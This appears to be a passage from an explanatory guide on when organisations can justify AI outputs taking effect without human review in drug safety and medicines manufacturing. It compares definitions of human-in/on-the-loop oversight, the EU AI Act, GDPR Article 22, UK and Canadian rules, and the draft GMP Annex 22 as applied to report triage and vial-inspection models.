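# Justifying the absence of human oversight in AI-supported processes

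## What it means for an AI-supported process to run without human oversight

In the everyday sense, an AI-supported process runs without human oversight when a system's outputs take effect and no person has approved them or watched the system at work. An organisation that wants to operate this way in work on medicines, their safety or medical devices has to be able to justify it. A working group of regulators, companies and academics wrote in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), that the absence of a person in or on the loop "should be substantiated by a risk assessment", with measures in place to reduce the risk. A single task is the easiest way to see what "in" and "on" the loop mean.

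### One task under four arrangements

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. Doctors, patients and others report adverse events, and a company has to sort these reports into serious and non-serious. "Serious" is a defined term that broadly covers events that killed the patient or threatened their life, put them in hospital or kept them there, left a lasting disability or caused a birth defect. Serious reports have to reach regulators sooner. CIOMS describes the handling of a report as a chain from collection and triage through data entry, quality review and medical assessment to other safety databases, such as those of regulators. Sorting comes early in that chain, so a wrong label can affect every later step.

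Suppose the company has software that reads each report and proposes a label. In the most cautious arrangement, a safety specialist reads the report, looks at the proposed label and decides. This is called human-in-the-loop oversight, which means that a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect.

If the software assigns the labels itself and sends the reports on, the specialist watches the figures, opens a sample of reports every day, and can correct a label or stop the system. This arrangement is called human-on-the-loop, which means the system acts by itself while a person monitors or checks its results and can intervene. The software will have sent most of the reports on before she looks at any of them.

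The company could also remove the specialist from the daily work. The head of drug safety, who decided that the software may sort reports, for which products and in which languages, could still withdraw it. In this arrangement, called human-in-command, people decide whether, when and how to use the system but do not necessarily see individual outputs. Nobody is assigned to check the labels. A physician who assesses the case later may still notice that a "non-serious" patient spent a week in hospital and correct the label, and the company can come to depend on such corrections without having decided to.

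Finally, the label itself might determine what happens next, so that a report marked non-serious goes straight into the database without anyone reading it first. The label is then an unreviewed output, meaning an AI output that takes effect without a person having checked it individually. People may still do a good deal of work elsewhere in the process; the head of drug safety is still in command, and a colleague may go through a sample at the end of the week. By this definition, most labels under the monitoring arrangement are unreviewed too.

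Industry guidance uses a finer scale. Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2026), in *The Role of Humans in the AI Age*, set out the five autonomy stages of a guide from ISPE, the professional association for pharmaceutical engineering:

| Stage | What the AI component does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs in parallel; nobody uses it for decisions | Carry on as before |
| 2 | Supports decisions | Take an active decision on every output |
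| 3 | Carries out a step of the process | Control and correct it |
| 4 | Carries out a step and controls itself | Step in when it signals an input or output outside the specified range |
| 5 | Carries out a step, controls and corrects itself | Have no set task within the step |

They place most AI-supported intake of safety reports at stage 2, and think recurring cases could reach stage 3 or even 4 once a company has shown that its extraction is reliable. They already assign stage 4 to automated visual inspection of injectable medicines, in which cameras and software look for cracks, particles and wrong filling levels. The scale is useful because it distinguishes a person who looks for errors from one who waits for an alarm, while the term "on-the-loop" covers both.

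### Where the definitions part company

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) names all three arrangements as ways to achieve proper oversight, and CIOMS based its own definitions on that text. The guidelines define in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle" and on-the-loop as the capability to intervene during the system's design and to monitor its operation. Because both definitions describe what a person is able to do, a process still meets the wording for in-the-loop if a specialist can overrule each label but never does. Some on-the-loop oversight also takes place before the first report arrives.

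CIOMS does not distinguish consistently between in-the-loop and on-the-loop. In the executive summary of the same report, in-the-loop means that "the decision is the end result of a human-machine interaction", and on-the-loop means that the machine makes a decision or returns a result "that is checked by a human". A specialist who confirms every label after the software has assigned it seems to be on the loop under the summary's definition, since she checks a machine's result, but she is in the loop under the glossary's, since she can intervene in every decision cycle. Elsewhere CIOMS suggests a "high percentage of human-in-the-loop" in the early stages of deployment, which treats the term as a quantity that an organisation can raise or lower. The working group concedes that the boundaries "may vary according to sources".

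Manufacturing guidance uses only one of the three terms, human-in-the-loop. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft addition on AI to the European rules for making medicines (PIC/S is a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates), uses it where a model serves "to give an input to a decision made by a human operator". It also uses the term for generative AI in less critical work, where it means that qualified staff are responsible for the suitability of the outputs. Neither passage includes a check of every output in the definition. Under *Annex 22*, such a check may become necessary, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the organisation has tested the model. On this reading, an operator could be "in the loop" and leave some outputs unexamined, which few readers of the Commission's wording would expect.

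The sources differ most on what "oversight" means. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, takes it to mean "the active involvement of at least one human operator" who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. The paper concentrates on real-time oversight, when an operator can still act before an output takes effect. A head of drug safety who only governs the software would not be providing oversight in this sense. CIOMS extends human oversight to design, implementation and analysis, and holds that "some level of human oversight is always required". The EDPS and CIOMS could therefore agree on all the facts about a sorting process and still differ on whether it runs without human oversight.

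The label is therefore a poor basis for a justification. An inspector who reads "human-on-the-loop" may picture a daily check of every report or a chart that someone opens once a quarter. A sentence that states what the person does, to which outputs and when is much less ambiguous.

### Three things that can be missing

"No human oversight" can mean that nobody checks individual outputs, that nobody monitors the system while it runs, or that nobody is accountable for it. These are separate questions that call for different answers, although people argue about them as if they were one.

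An organisation can argue for no longer checking each output. CIOMS acknowledges that human review does not by itself guarantee accuracy, and that people miss very rare errors more readily than frequent ones, which makes review less dependable when a system seldom fails. Some errors are also hard to see when outputs are reviewed one at a time. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug maker that used an AI tool to classify deviations, the recorded departures from manufacturing procedure, by risk. The quality team approved every classification because each looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared sites and found that the tool had rated every deviation from one of them medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site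 did packaging. It gave deviations a lower rating when it did not find words such as "sterile", and some of them should have been rated high risk.

This is one consultant's account of one client, without numbers, so it cannot show how often such things happen. A person was involved in every decision, but only a comparison of a few months of results revealed the error. If the company had kept the approvals and dropped the periodic review, the error would presumably have continued. The approvals may still have caught other kinds of errors, but determining what reviewers catch requires measurement.

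The case for going without live monitoring depends on how fast a wrong output does harm and whether anyone can undo it. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because it can prevent harm that a later audit could only record. That is hard to dispute for a vehicle or an infusion pump. But a wrongly sorted safety report usually does harm over days, so a check the next morning might catch most of what live monitoring would have caught. CIOMS describes retrospective checks of this kind, on either a sample of the outputs or all of them. It also recommends monitoring after release, even for a static system (one that no longer learns) that has outperformed people in validation. An organisation can therefore make a case for omitting live monitoring, but would find it much harder to justify never checking the results.

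There is no justification for leaving out the people who are accountable for the system. CIOMS notes that pharmacovigilance systems have to comply with the existing rules whether or not they contain AI, so the company is responsible if a death is reported late, whether a person or software sorted the report. Buying the software from someone else does not change this much, because PIC/S would have the manufacturer hold and review a model's documentation even when a supplier trained and tested it. The organisation also cannot pass the responsibility down to a reviewer. The EDPS warns against adding a person to a process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions, and adds that where an operator accepts outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated. A company with such a reviewer already has something close to unreviewed outputs, but has not justified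 the lack of review.

### The absence can be partial

An organisation can remove human review from some of a system's outputs and keep it for others. When it sorts safety reports, marking a harmless event as serious makes extra work for someone, but marking a serious event as non-serious may hold back a warning that patients need. If a seriousness algorithm starts to miss serious cases, CIOMS suggests, people could review every case it has classed as non-serious until they understand the problem. Reports labelled "serious" would meanwhile go on without a check of that label, because a mistake there does less harm.

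Outputs can also be divided in other ways. PIC/S ask manufacturers to split a model's inputs, where applicable, into subgroups, such as site, equipment or type of defect, and to consider whether a model should return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. The undecided cases can then go to a person while the rest pass. Stockton and colleagues similarly reserve the higher autonomy stages for recurring cases. CIOMS distinguishes between tasks. It thinks blacking out personal data or coding drugs and events may need very little human intervention, but deciding whether a drug caused an event often needs a person because the relevant clinical context may not be in the data.

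Removing the reviewer can also change how the software should behave. CIOMS gives the example of duplicate detection, the search for two reports of the same event. If a person will check each suspected pair, the software can flag weaker matches. If it deletes suspected duplicates before the statistical analysis without review, its threshold should be more conservative, because a wrong match would remove a genuine report with no one to catch the error. Test results from the reviewed version therefore can't be assumed to apply to the unreviewed one.

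### Quality systems, intended use and risk

Everything so far takes place inside a quality system, the documented responsibilities, procedures and records by which a regulated organisation controls its work and shows that it does. For makers of animal medicines in the EU, Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* lists the contents as documented management oversight, self-inspection, controls for staff, premises and equipment, management of outsourced work, and the handling of complaints and recalls. For AI, the most important part is showing that the work is controlled, because an inspector who arrives two years after a company decided to let software sort reports on its own has to judge that decision from what the company wrote down at the time.

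GxP is the collective name for the good-practice rules on medicines, where the x stands for the activity, as in GMP for good manufacturing practice and GVP for good pharmacovigilance practice. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) treats AI in manufacturing as one more control that a company has to justify and defend under these rules, like the others.

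The intended use is the approved description of the task, inputs, limits and users for which an organisation accepts a system. PIC/S want it to cover both common and rare variations in the input, and someone who knows the process to take responsibility for it before acceptance testing begins. For the sorting software, it might read "English-language reports from health professionals about products on the market". A patient's letter in Portuguese would then fall outside the intended use, even if the software reads Portuguese well. The failure at Bhandari's packaging site also involved using a tool outside its intended use, and his client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

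Quality risk management is the systematic assessment, control, communication and review of risks to quality and patients. CIOMS characterises a risk by the likelihood and impact of a bad outcome. Mitigation measures are controls that make an error less likely, less harmful or easier to detect, and the residual risk is what remains once they are in place. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 2,000 are serious, and its software marks 1% of the serious ones, or 20 reports, as non-serious. A second program searches the reports marked non-serious for words such as "hospital" and "died" and finds 15 of the 20. The residual risk is the remaining five a year, weighted by how much a delay in each could harm patients. Five late reports of liver failure under a new drug would therefore be a much greater risk than five late reports of a well-known rash.

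### The order of the work

The oversight justification is the approved record of which outputs go unreviewed, why the residual risk is acceptable and which measures keep it acceptable. The organisation first checks whether the law and the rules of its field allow the process to run without oversight, because a prohibition would make the remaining steps pointless. It then measures what the current reviewer catches, so that it can assess the risk of going without review and choose other measures to do the reviewer's work. After these steps, it writes the justification and has it approved. It then needs to keep the record up to date, because the software, the incoming reports and the surrounding process all change, and the original justification may no longer hold.

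## When general law allows a decision without a human

The first thing to check is whether the law allows a process to run without human oversight, which depends on different facts under different laws. The EU's AI Act applies according to a system's purpose. Data protection law in the EU and the UK applies according to how a decision affects the person concerned, and Canada's rules for its federal departments apply according to how serious and lasting the effects could be. A process can therefore be lawful under one set of rules and unlawful under another.

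### Which systems the AI Act's oversight rule covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight only of systems that it classifies as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product before it goes on sale. Many medical devices fit this description. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists such uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive.

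Drug safety and medicines manufacture are not among the eight areas. Software that sorts reports of side effects therefore seems to fall outside the oversight rule, unless it qualifies as a medical device.

According to the Commission, a provider (the company that puts a system on the market or into service) cannot take the system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because adding a person does not change what the system is for. If a deployer (the organisation that uses a system) gives a system that was not high-risk a new, high-risk purpose, the deployer becomes its provider. This happens, for example, when a deployer sets up a general-purpose language model to score loan applicants.

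### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 sets out the oversight rule in five paragraphs. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, reprints and explains them in a non-binding guide for companies.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, including by giving them a suitable interface. Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

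Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, an insulin pump might have a built-in dose limit and come with an instruction for a clinic to check the glucose records every week.

Paragraph 4 is about the people whom the deployer assigns to oversight. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, they can:

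- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

AESIA recommends countering automation bias with training and a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately shows users wrong outputs to test how much they trust it.

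None of these four paragraphs requires a person to approve an output before it is used. They describe abilities, in that people "can" oversee the system and have the means to override it. The reference to levels of autonomy also implies that some high-risk systems will act by themselves. The better reading is therefore that Article 14 allows unreviewed outputs but not a high-risk system that nobody can oversee.

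AESIA writes in its guide that human intervention in every decision cycle "in many cases is not possible or desirable". It is stricter when it discusses automation bias, writing that the people who work with a system have to evaluate its output and make the final decision. It also gives a warning example in which a faulty sensor leads an insulin system to propose the wrong dose, no doctor checks it and the patient injects it. These stricter remarks fit systems that advise a human decision-maker, which the paragraph on automation bias specifically mentions, so they are weak evidence for a duty to check everything.

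Proportionality could still require a human check before each output takes effect in a particular case, because that may be the only measure that matches a risk of severe, immediate and irreversible harm. For less dangerous systems, monitoring and a working stop procedure could be enough. AESIA adds that testing and governance have to be more demanding when people can exercise less oversight. It lists human-in-command as a possible form of oversight, but a company that relied on it alone would still have to explain how anyone oversees the system "during the period in which they are in use", as paragraph 1 requires.

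Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 makes an individual output depend on human confirmation. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum on the ground that the double check is disproportionate. The legislators explicitly required prior approval here and could have done so elsewhere, which supports the looser reading of the other paragraphs.

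The provider records the oversight measures in the system's technical documentation, and the deployer needs a description of them in the instructions for use. Article 14 does not require anyone to justify the lack of a check on each output. But the duty to match oversight to risk makes a justification necessary in practice, because an authority can ask why the deployer thought monitoring was enough.

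### The self-assessment that takes a system out of the high-risk class

A provider can exempt a system used in an Annex III area if the system meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). These conditions describe tasks that typically do not materially influence a decision, and the Commission wants providers to interpret them narrowly.

The first condition covers narrow procedural tasks. A system that files school applications by the grade applied for would qualify. A system that sorts visa documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates would also qualify, as long as it does not hide or rank anything. Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgement, so the exemption would no longer apply. A system that flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them to the applicant could also qualify.

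The second condition covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report. The improvement must not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. The third covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a tool that compares a benefit office's completed eligibility checks. Such a system may point out an unusual decision, but it must not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review, which the Commission defines as a meaningful review that also considers what the first assessor took into account. An organisation that relies on this condition therefore cannot remove the human reviewer.

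The fourth condition covers preparatory tasks. Software that finds the relevant legal provisions for a benefits officer is preparatory because it does not evaluate the claim, but software that recommends a refusal is not, even if the officer makes the final decision.

A system that meets one of the conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. The Commission would also assess connected components together, so a provider could not split a benefits system into separate components for reading, scoring and letter-writing and exempt each one if their joint output shapes the decision. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their work.

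The Commission writes that there is no separate assessment of significant risk beyond the four conditions for the exemption. A provider therefore cannot exempt a loan-scoring model by showing that it makes very few errors. In a quality system's risk assessment, by contrast, the error rate would be central.

Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. It must also register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to national authorities on request. The law firm memo *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (Paul, Weiss, 2026) reports that the Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but that Parliament and the Council kept a simpler version. The register entry still names the condition the provider relies on but no longer summarises the grounds, so the provider's own assessment is now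 the record of its reasoning.

These readings could change. The Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. In its alert *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that businesses had until 23 July 2026 to comment on the draft and warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

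### When these duties begin

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them:

| System | Articles 6 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of a use in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because of a product in Annex I, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

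The rules apply to a system already on the market or in service by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The reform did not amend Article 14 or the conditions in Article 6(3), according to the list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did narrow the product route, because software used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

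Another change could matter more to makers of medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules specifying where product law already gives equal or better protection than the Act. In those areas it may limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A manufacturer preparing a device for 2028 therefore can't yet be sure which oversight requirements it will have to meet.

### GDPR Article 22

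Data protection law already applies, and it can forbid an automated decision that the AI Act would allow. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right also covers decisions made without AI, such as when a fixed rule in a spreadsheet rejects every applicant below a certain income.

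The article permits such decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards. Decisions based on especially sensitive data, including health data, also need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable protective measures.

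When an exception applies, Article 22 therefore requires a person who can reopen a case when someone objects, but not a review of each output. The organisation needs staff with the authority to change the result, and a way for the affected person to reach them.

If no exception applies, a person has to take a meaningful part in the decision. The European data protection authorities say in their joint guidelines on automated decisions that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EDPS suggests a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It cites a British police force that used software to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS offers the presumption as practical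 advice and expressly not as a legal interpretation. A regulator would still look for this kind of reliance in a process where reviewers almost never disagree with the system.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency to explain her score and to erase data she believed were wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

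The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. On that basis, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that otherwise the bank might avoid Article 22 by saying that an employee made the decision, while the agency, which held the relevant information, avoided it by saying that the bank did. The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person does not object.

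For an organisation that buys or sells AI outputs, this means that the legally relevant decision may be made earlier than its process chart suggests. Adding an employee at the end does not settle where that decision is made if the result nearly always follows the score. It remains unclear how often the score has to be decisive, because the judgment gives no percentage and "almost every case" is a clear-cut example.

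The GDPR also requires the organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that the organisation must intelligibly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a formula alone is not enough. The organisation usually has to carry out a data protection impact assessment too.

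The EU's digital reform has not changed Article 22 of the GDPR so far, so an organisation preparing a justification now has to work with the existing text. The Omnibus adopted in July 2026 amends the AI Act and the EU's regulations on aviation and machinery. Changes to the GDPR are going through a separate legislative process, as Paul, Weiss noted that month. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would recast the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are permitted, and clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would help lenders in particular, because under the current wording one can argue that automation is merely convenient.

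### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The UK has changed its default from prohibiting these decisions to allowing most of them. Its 2025 Act replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. The new articles cover a similar set of decisions, those with a legal or similarly significant effect and no "meaningful human involvement". For most of these, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but it does need an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and must provide safeguards.

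The organisation must tell people about decisions taken about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, a human may have to review a case afterwards but does not have to approve each output beforehand.

The older approach still applies to sensitive data such as health records. A significant decision based even partly on such data may be fully automated only with explicit consent, or if there is both a ground in contract or law and a substantial public interest. The Act also bars fully automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new lawful basis for purposes such as preventing crime.

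To judge whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful involvement. An organisation that claims its reviewer's involvement puts a decision outside these articles should therefore record what the reviewer sees, how much time they have and how often they depart from the system's result. If it accepts that the decision is automated, it should record the safeguards instead. For many organisations, accepting this may be easier to defend, because they no longer have to prove that a hurried reviewer makes a difference.

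### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's federal government comes closest to a direct rule on when a human must decide. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as amended in 2025, binds federal departments but not private companies. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people and systems that support the officials who make those decisions, so adding an official does not exempt a system.

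Before a department uses a system, it completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decision's effects on people. The score gives one of four impact levels:

| Level | Score, as a share of the maximum | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system |
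| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human |

At levels III and IV, people also have to intervene at defined points in the process. This is stricter than anything in Article 14(1)–(4) of the AI Act because it applies to each decision.

Departments have some influence over the score because the questionnaire also awards points for mitigation, such as consultation, data quality checks and appeal procedures. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may deduct 15% from its impact score. Suppose a system scores 56%, which is level III. The deduction lowers the score to about 48%, which is level II, and the system may then make the final decision. Good safeguards can therefore remove the need for a human decision-maker, which is reasonable if they work. But the points are based on the department's own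 answers, so a documented procedure can earn the same points whether or not it catches errors.

Departments have to publish the results of the assessment, which provides a partial check. They also have to tell people that the decision involves automation, explain the outcome and offer a way to challenge it. From level II upwards, they must also get a review from outside experts. The requirements grow with the level, so a low score spares a department much more than the expense of a reviewer.

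### A loan, a benefit and a filing tool

Three hypothetical systems show how the laws combine. One refuses consumer loans for a bank, one refuses welfare benefits for a public authority, and one files incoming documents inside an organisation. The table shows whether the laws usually allow each system to work without a person approving every output.

| | Loan refusal | Benefit refusal | Document filing |
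|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with effective oversight | Yes, with effective oversight | Yes; usually not high-risk |
| GDPR Article 22 | Only under an exception | In practice, only if a law authorises it | Yes; no significant decision |
| UK Act | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with safeguards; stricter for health data | Yes; no significant decision |
| Canada's Directive | Does not apply to a private bank | Yes at levels I and II, no at III and IV | Yes, if it applies at all |

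The AI Act is the easier test for the bank. Annex III includes scoring people's creditworthiness. The bank cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3) because this scoring evaluates people's finances, which makes it profiling. From December 2027, the bank will need people who can monitor and override the model, but they won't have to approve each refusal.

Article 22 of the GDPR is harder to satisfy, because the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. The bank must show that the automation is necessary for the contract, obtain the applicant's explicit consent or rely on a law that authorises the decision. In the first two cases, it must also offer the applicant human intervention. If the bank buys the score from an agency and follows it nearly every time, the agency needs a legal ground as well. The answer changes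 if the applicant is a company, because the Commission does not treat a system that only assesses companies as high-risk and the GDPR protects people, not companies.

Only one of the GDPR's exceptions is available to the benefits authority. It has no contract with the claimant, and someone who depends on the money can hardly consent freely. So however accurate its system is, the authority needs a law that permits the automated decision and protects the claimant. A disability benefit also involves health data, so the stricter conditions in both the EU and the UK apply. In Canada, the refusal of a long-term disability pension would probably reach level III, where a human has to decide, while a small one-off payment might stay at level II.

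The authority could also automate only some of the decisions. The EDPS describes a welfare system that alerts an official when a claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared, and hands the case over if necessary. Approvals could then go out automatically, while an official decides every case that might end in refusal. This might lower the Canadian impact score, but it would not change the system's class under the AI Act, because the system would still evaluate people's eligibility for benefits.

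The filing tool passes easily as long as it only files. Annex III does not cover its use in an ordinary company. It might cover its use in the benefits office, and the provider would then have to document the narrow procedural task and register the tool. If the office later uses the tool to put "weak" claims at the bottom of the pile, the tool is ranking people's cases and loses the exemption. Its output might also begin to affect claimants significantly, in which case Article 22 would apply. These legal changes could happen with almost no change to the software, so the organisation has to repeat the legal check whenever it changes what the tool is for.

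The software that sorts reports of side effects has to judge a report's content to label it "serious". It would therefore probably fail the test for a narrow procedural task, but that test does not apply because drug safety is outside Annex III. The label is also not normally a decision about the patient with the kind of effect that Article 22 requires. General law therefore largely allows a company to use this software without human review, even though a wrong label could delay a warning to thousands of patients. Limits on its use have to come from the rules on medicines.

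## When medicines regulators accept outputs that no person reviews

The most detailed text on this question is Annex 22, the draft AI addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. It covers the manufacture of medicines but not drug safety, so software that sorts reports of side effects is outside its scope. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) plans separate question-and-answer guidance for such software. The public consultation is planned for the second quarter of 2027, according to the minutes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026). Until then, a drug-safety department has the CIOMS report and the ordinary pharmacovigilance rules. It can also borrow the reasoning in Annex 22, most of which is not specific to manufacturing.

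EMA's working group of inspectors wrote the draft with PIC/S. It went out for consultation from July to October 2025, alongside revised drafts of Annex 11 on computerised systems and Chapter 4 on documentation. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. In February 2026 EMA expected a final text by the end of the year, but the June minutes gave early 2027 for publication, and Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a draft in its newsletter of 17 November 2026. A company that prepares a justification now is working from a text that is not binding and may change, but because inspectors wrote it, it is good evidence of what they will look for.

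### Which models the draft allows

Annex 22 applies when a manufacturer uses a model trained on data in a critical application, meaning an application that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The model must be static, so it does not keep learning once in use, and deterministic, so identical inputs always give identical outputs. PIC/S would exclude all other models from critical applications, and it expressly names generative AI and large language models.

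These conditions make sense if testing is to replace a human reviewer, though the draft does not explain them. A manufacturer might test a model on a few thousand examples and then rely on the result for millions of units. If the model kept learning, it would soon differ from the version that passed the test. If it could give different answers to the same input, a single run through the test data would show only one of the possible answers for each example.

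Determinism guarantees only that a model gives the same output each time it receives the same input. That output can be wrong, and the model will then repeat the error whenever it receives that input. Two photographs of the same vial are never quite identical, so a deterministic model could still accept the vial on one pass and reject it on the next. An engineer can set some language models to give almost repeatable answers, but the draft would still exclude them by name.

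Manufacturers may use generative models in non-critical work, provided that qualified staff are responsible for the outputs. It is not clear whether those staff must read every output or can check samples. The cautious interpretation is that they must read every output, because the model has not undergone the testing that the annex requires for critical work.

A static model that decides whether a vial reaches a patient may therefore be able to run without anyone checking its outputs, even though a language model that summarises training records always needs a person to take responsibility for the text. The difference seems to depend much more on how well a manufacturer can test each model in advance than on how much harm a mistake could do.

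### The clauses, applied to a vial camera

The inspection of injectable medicines is a good example of how the clauses apply. According to IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a position paper from the international association of research-based drug companies, some jurisdictions require manufacturers to inspect every filled container, but manual inspection is slow and conventional image software often rejects good product. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model to accept or reject vials from photographs, and nobody looks at the vials afterwards.

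Clause 3.1 requires the manufacturer to describe the model's intended use, including its task, the normal range of inputs, its limitations and the inputs that could mislead it. For the camera, such inputs might include air bubbles that look like glass particles, or condensation on a cold vial. A process expert is responsible for the description, and the manufacturer must approve it before testing the model.

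Clause 4.2 requires acceptance criteria, which are the scores the model must reach in the test. The same expert role is responsible for them, and the company must again approve them in advance, so that nobody can choose the pass mark after seeing the result. The scores could include sensitivity (the share of defective vials the model rejects) and specificity (the share of good vials it accepts). Criteria may differ between subgroups. For example, a manufacturer would probably require higher sensitivity for cracks, which can let bacteria in, than for scratches on the outside of the glass.

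Clause 4.3 ("No decrease") requires these criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. Under the draft, the manufacturer should therefore know how well that process performs, which means measuring the performance of its human inspectors.

The test set also has to be large enough, in every subgroup, to give adequate statistical confidence, which is hard for rare defects. If a model catches all *n* cracked vials in a test, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the model's true sensitivity is at least 0.05^(1/*n*). With 20 cracked vials and no misses, this lower bound is only 86%. Showing 95% sensitivity takes 59 cracked vials without a miss, and showing 99% takes 299. A plant that sees a certain kind of crack twice a year may have to make defective vials on purpose, or keep an inspector because it has too little evidence for that subgroup.

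Under Clause 8.2, the system should record during testing which features of the data contributed to each result, for instance with a heat map of the parts of a photograph that mattered most. Someone must review these features before the company approves the test results. If the map highlights the edge of the label, the model may have learned to associate one printing batch with defects, and it would fail once the labels changed. This kind of review might also have exposed the reliance on words such as "sterile" in the deviation tool that Bhandari described.

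Under clause 9.2, the manufacturer must use a suitable confidence threshold and should consider an "undecided" result where confidence is very low. The draft does not specify what happens to undecided vials. Sending them to an inspector is the obvious choice, but the manufacturer could also reject them all and bear the cost. A threshold does not catch errors that the model makes with high confidence.

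Clause 10.5 applies only when a person makes the decision with the model's help, so it does not apply to the camera as described. But clauses 3.3 and 10.5 together determine how much testing the camera needs.

### Less testing in exchange for a monitored reviewer

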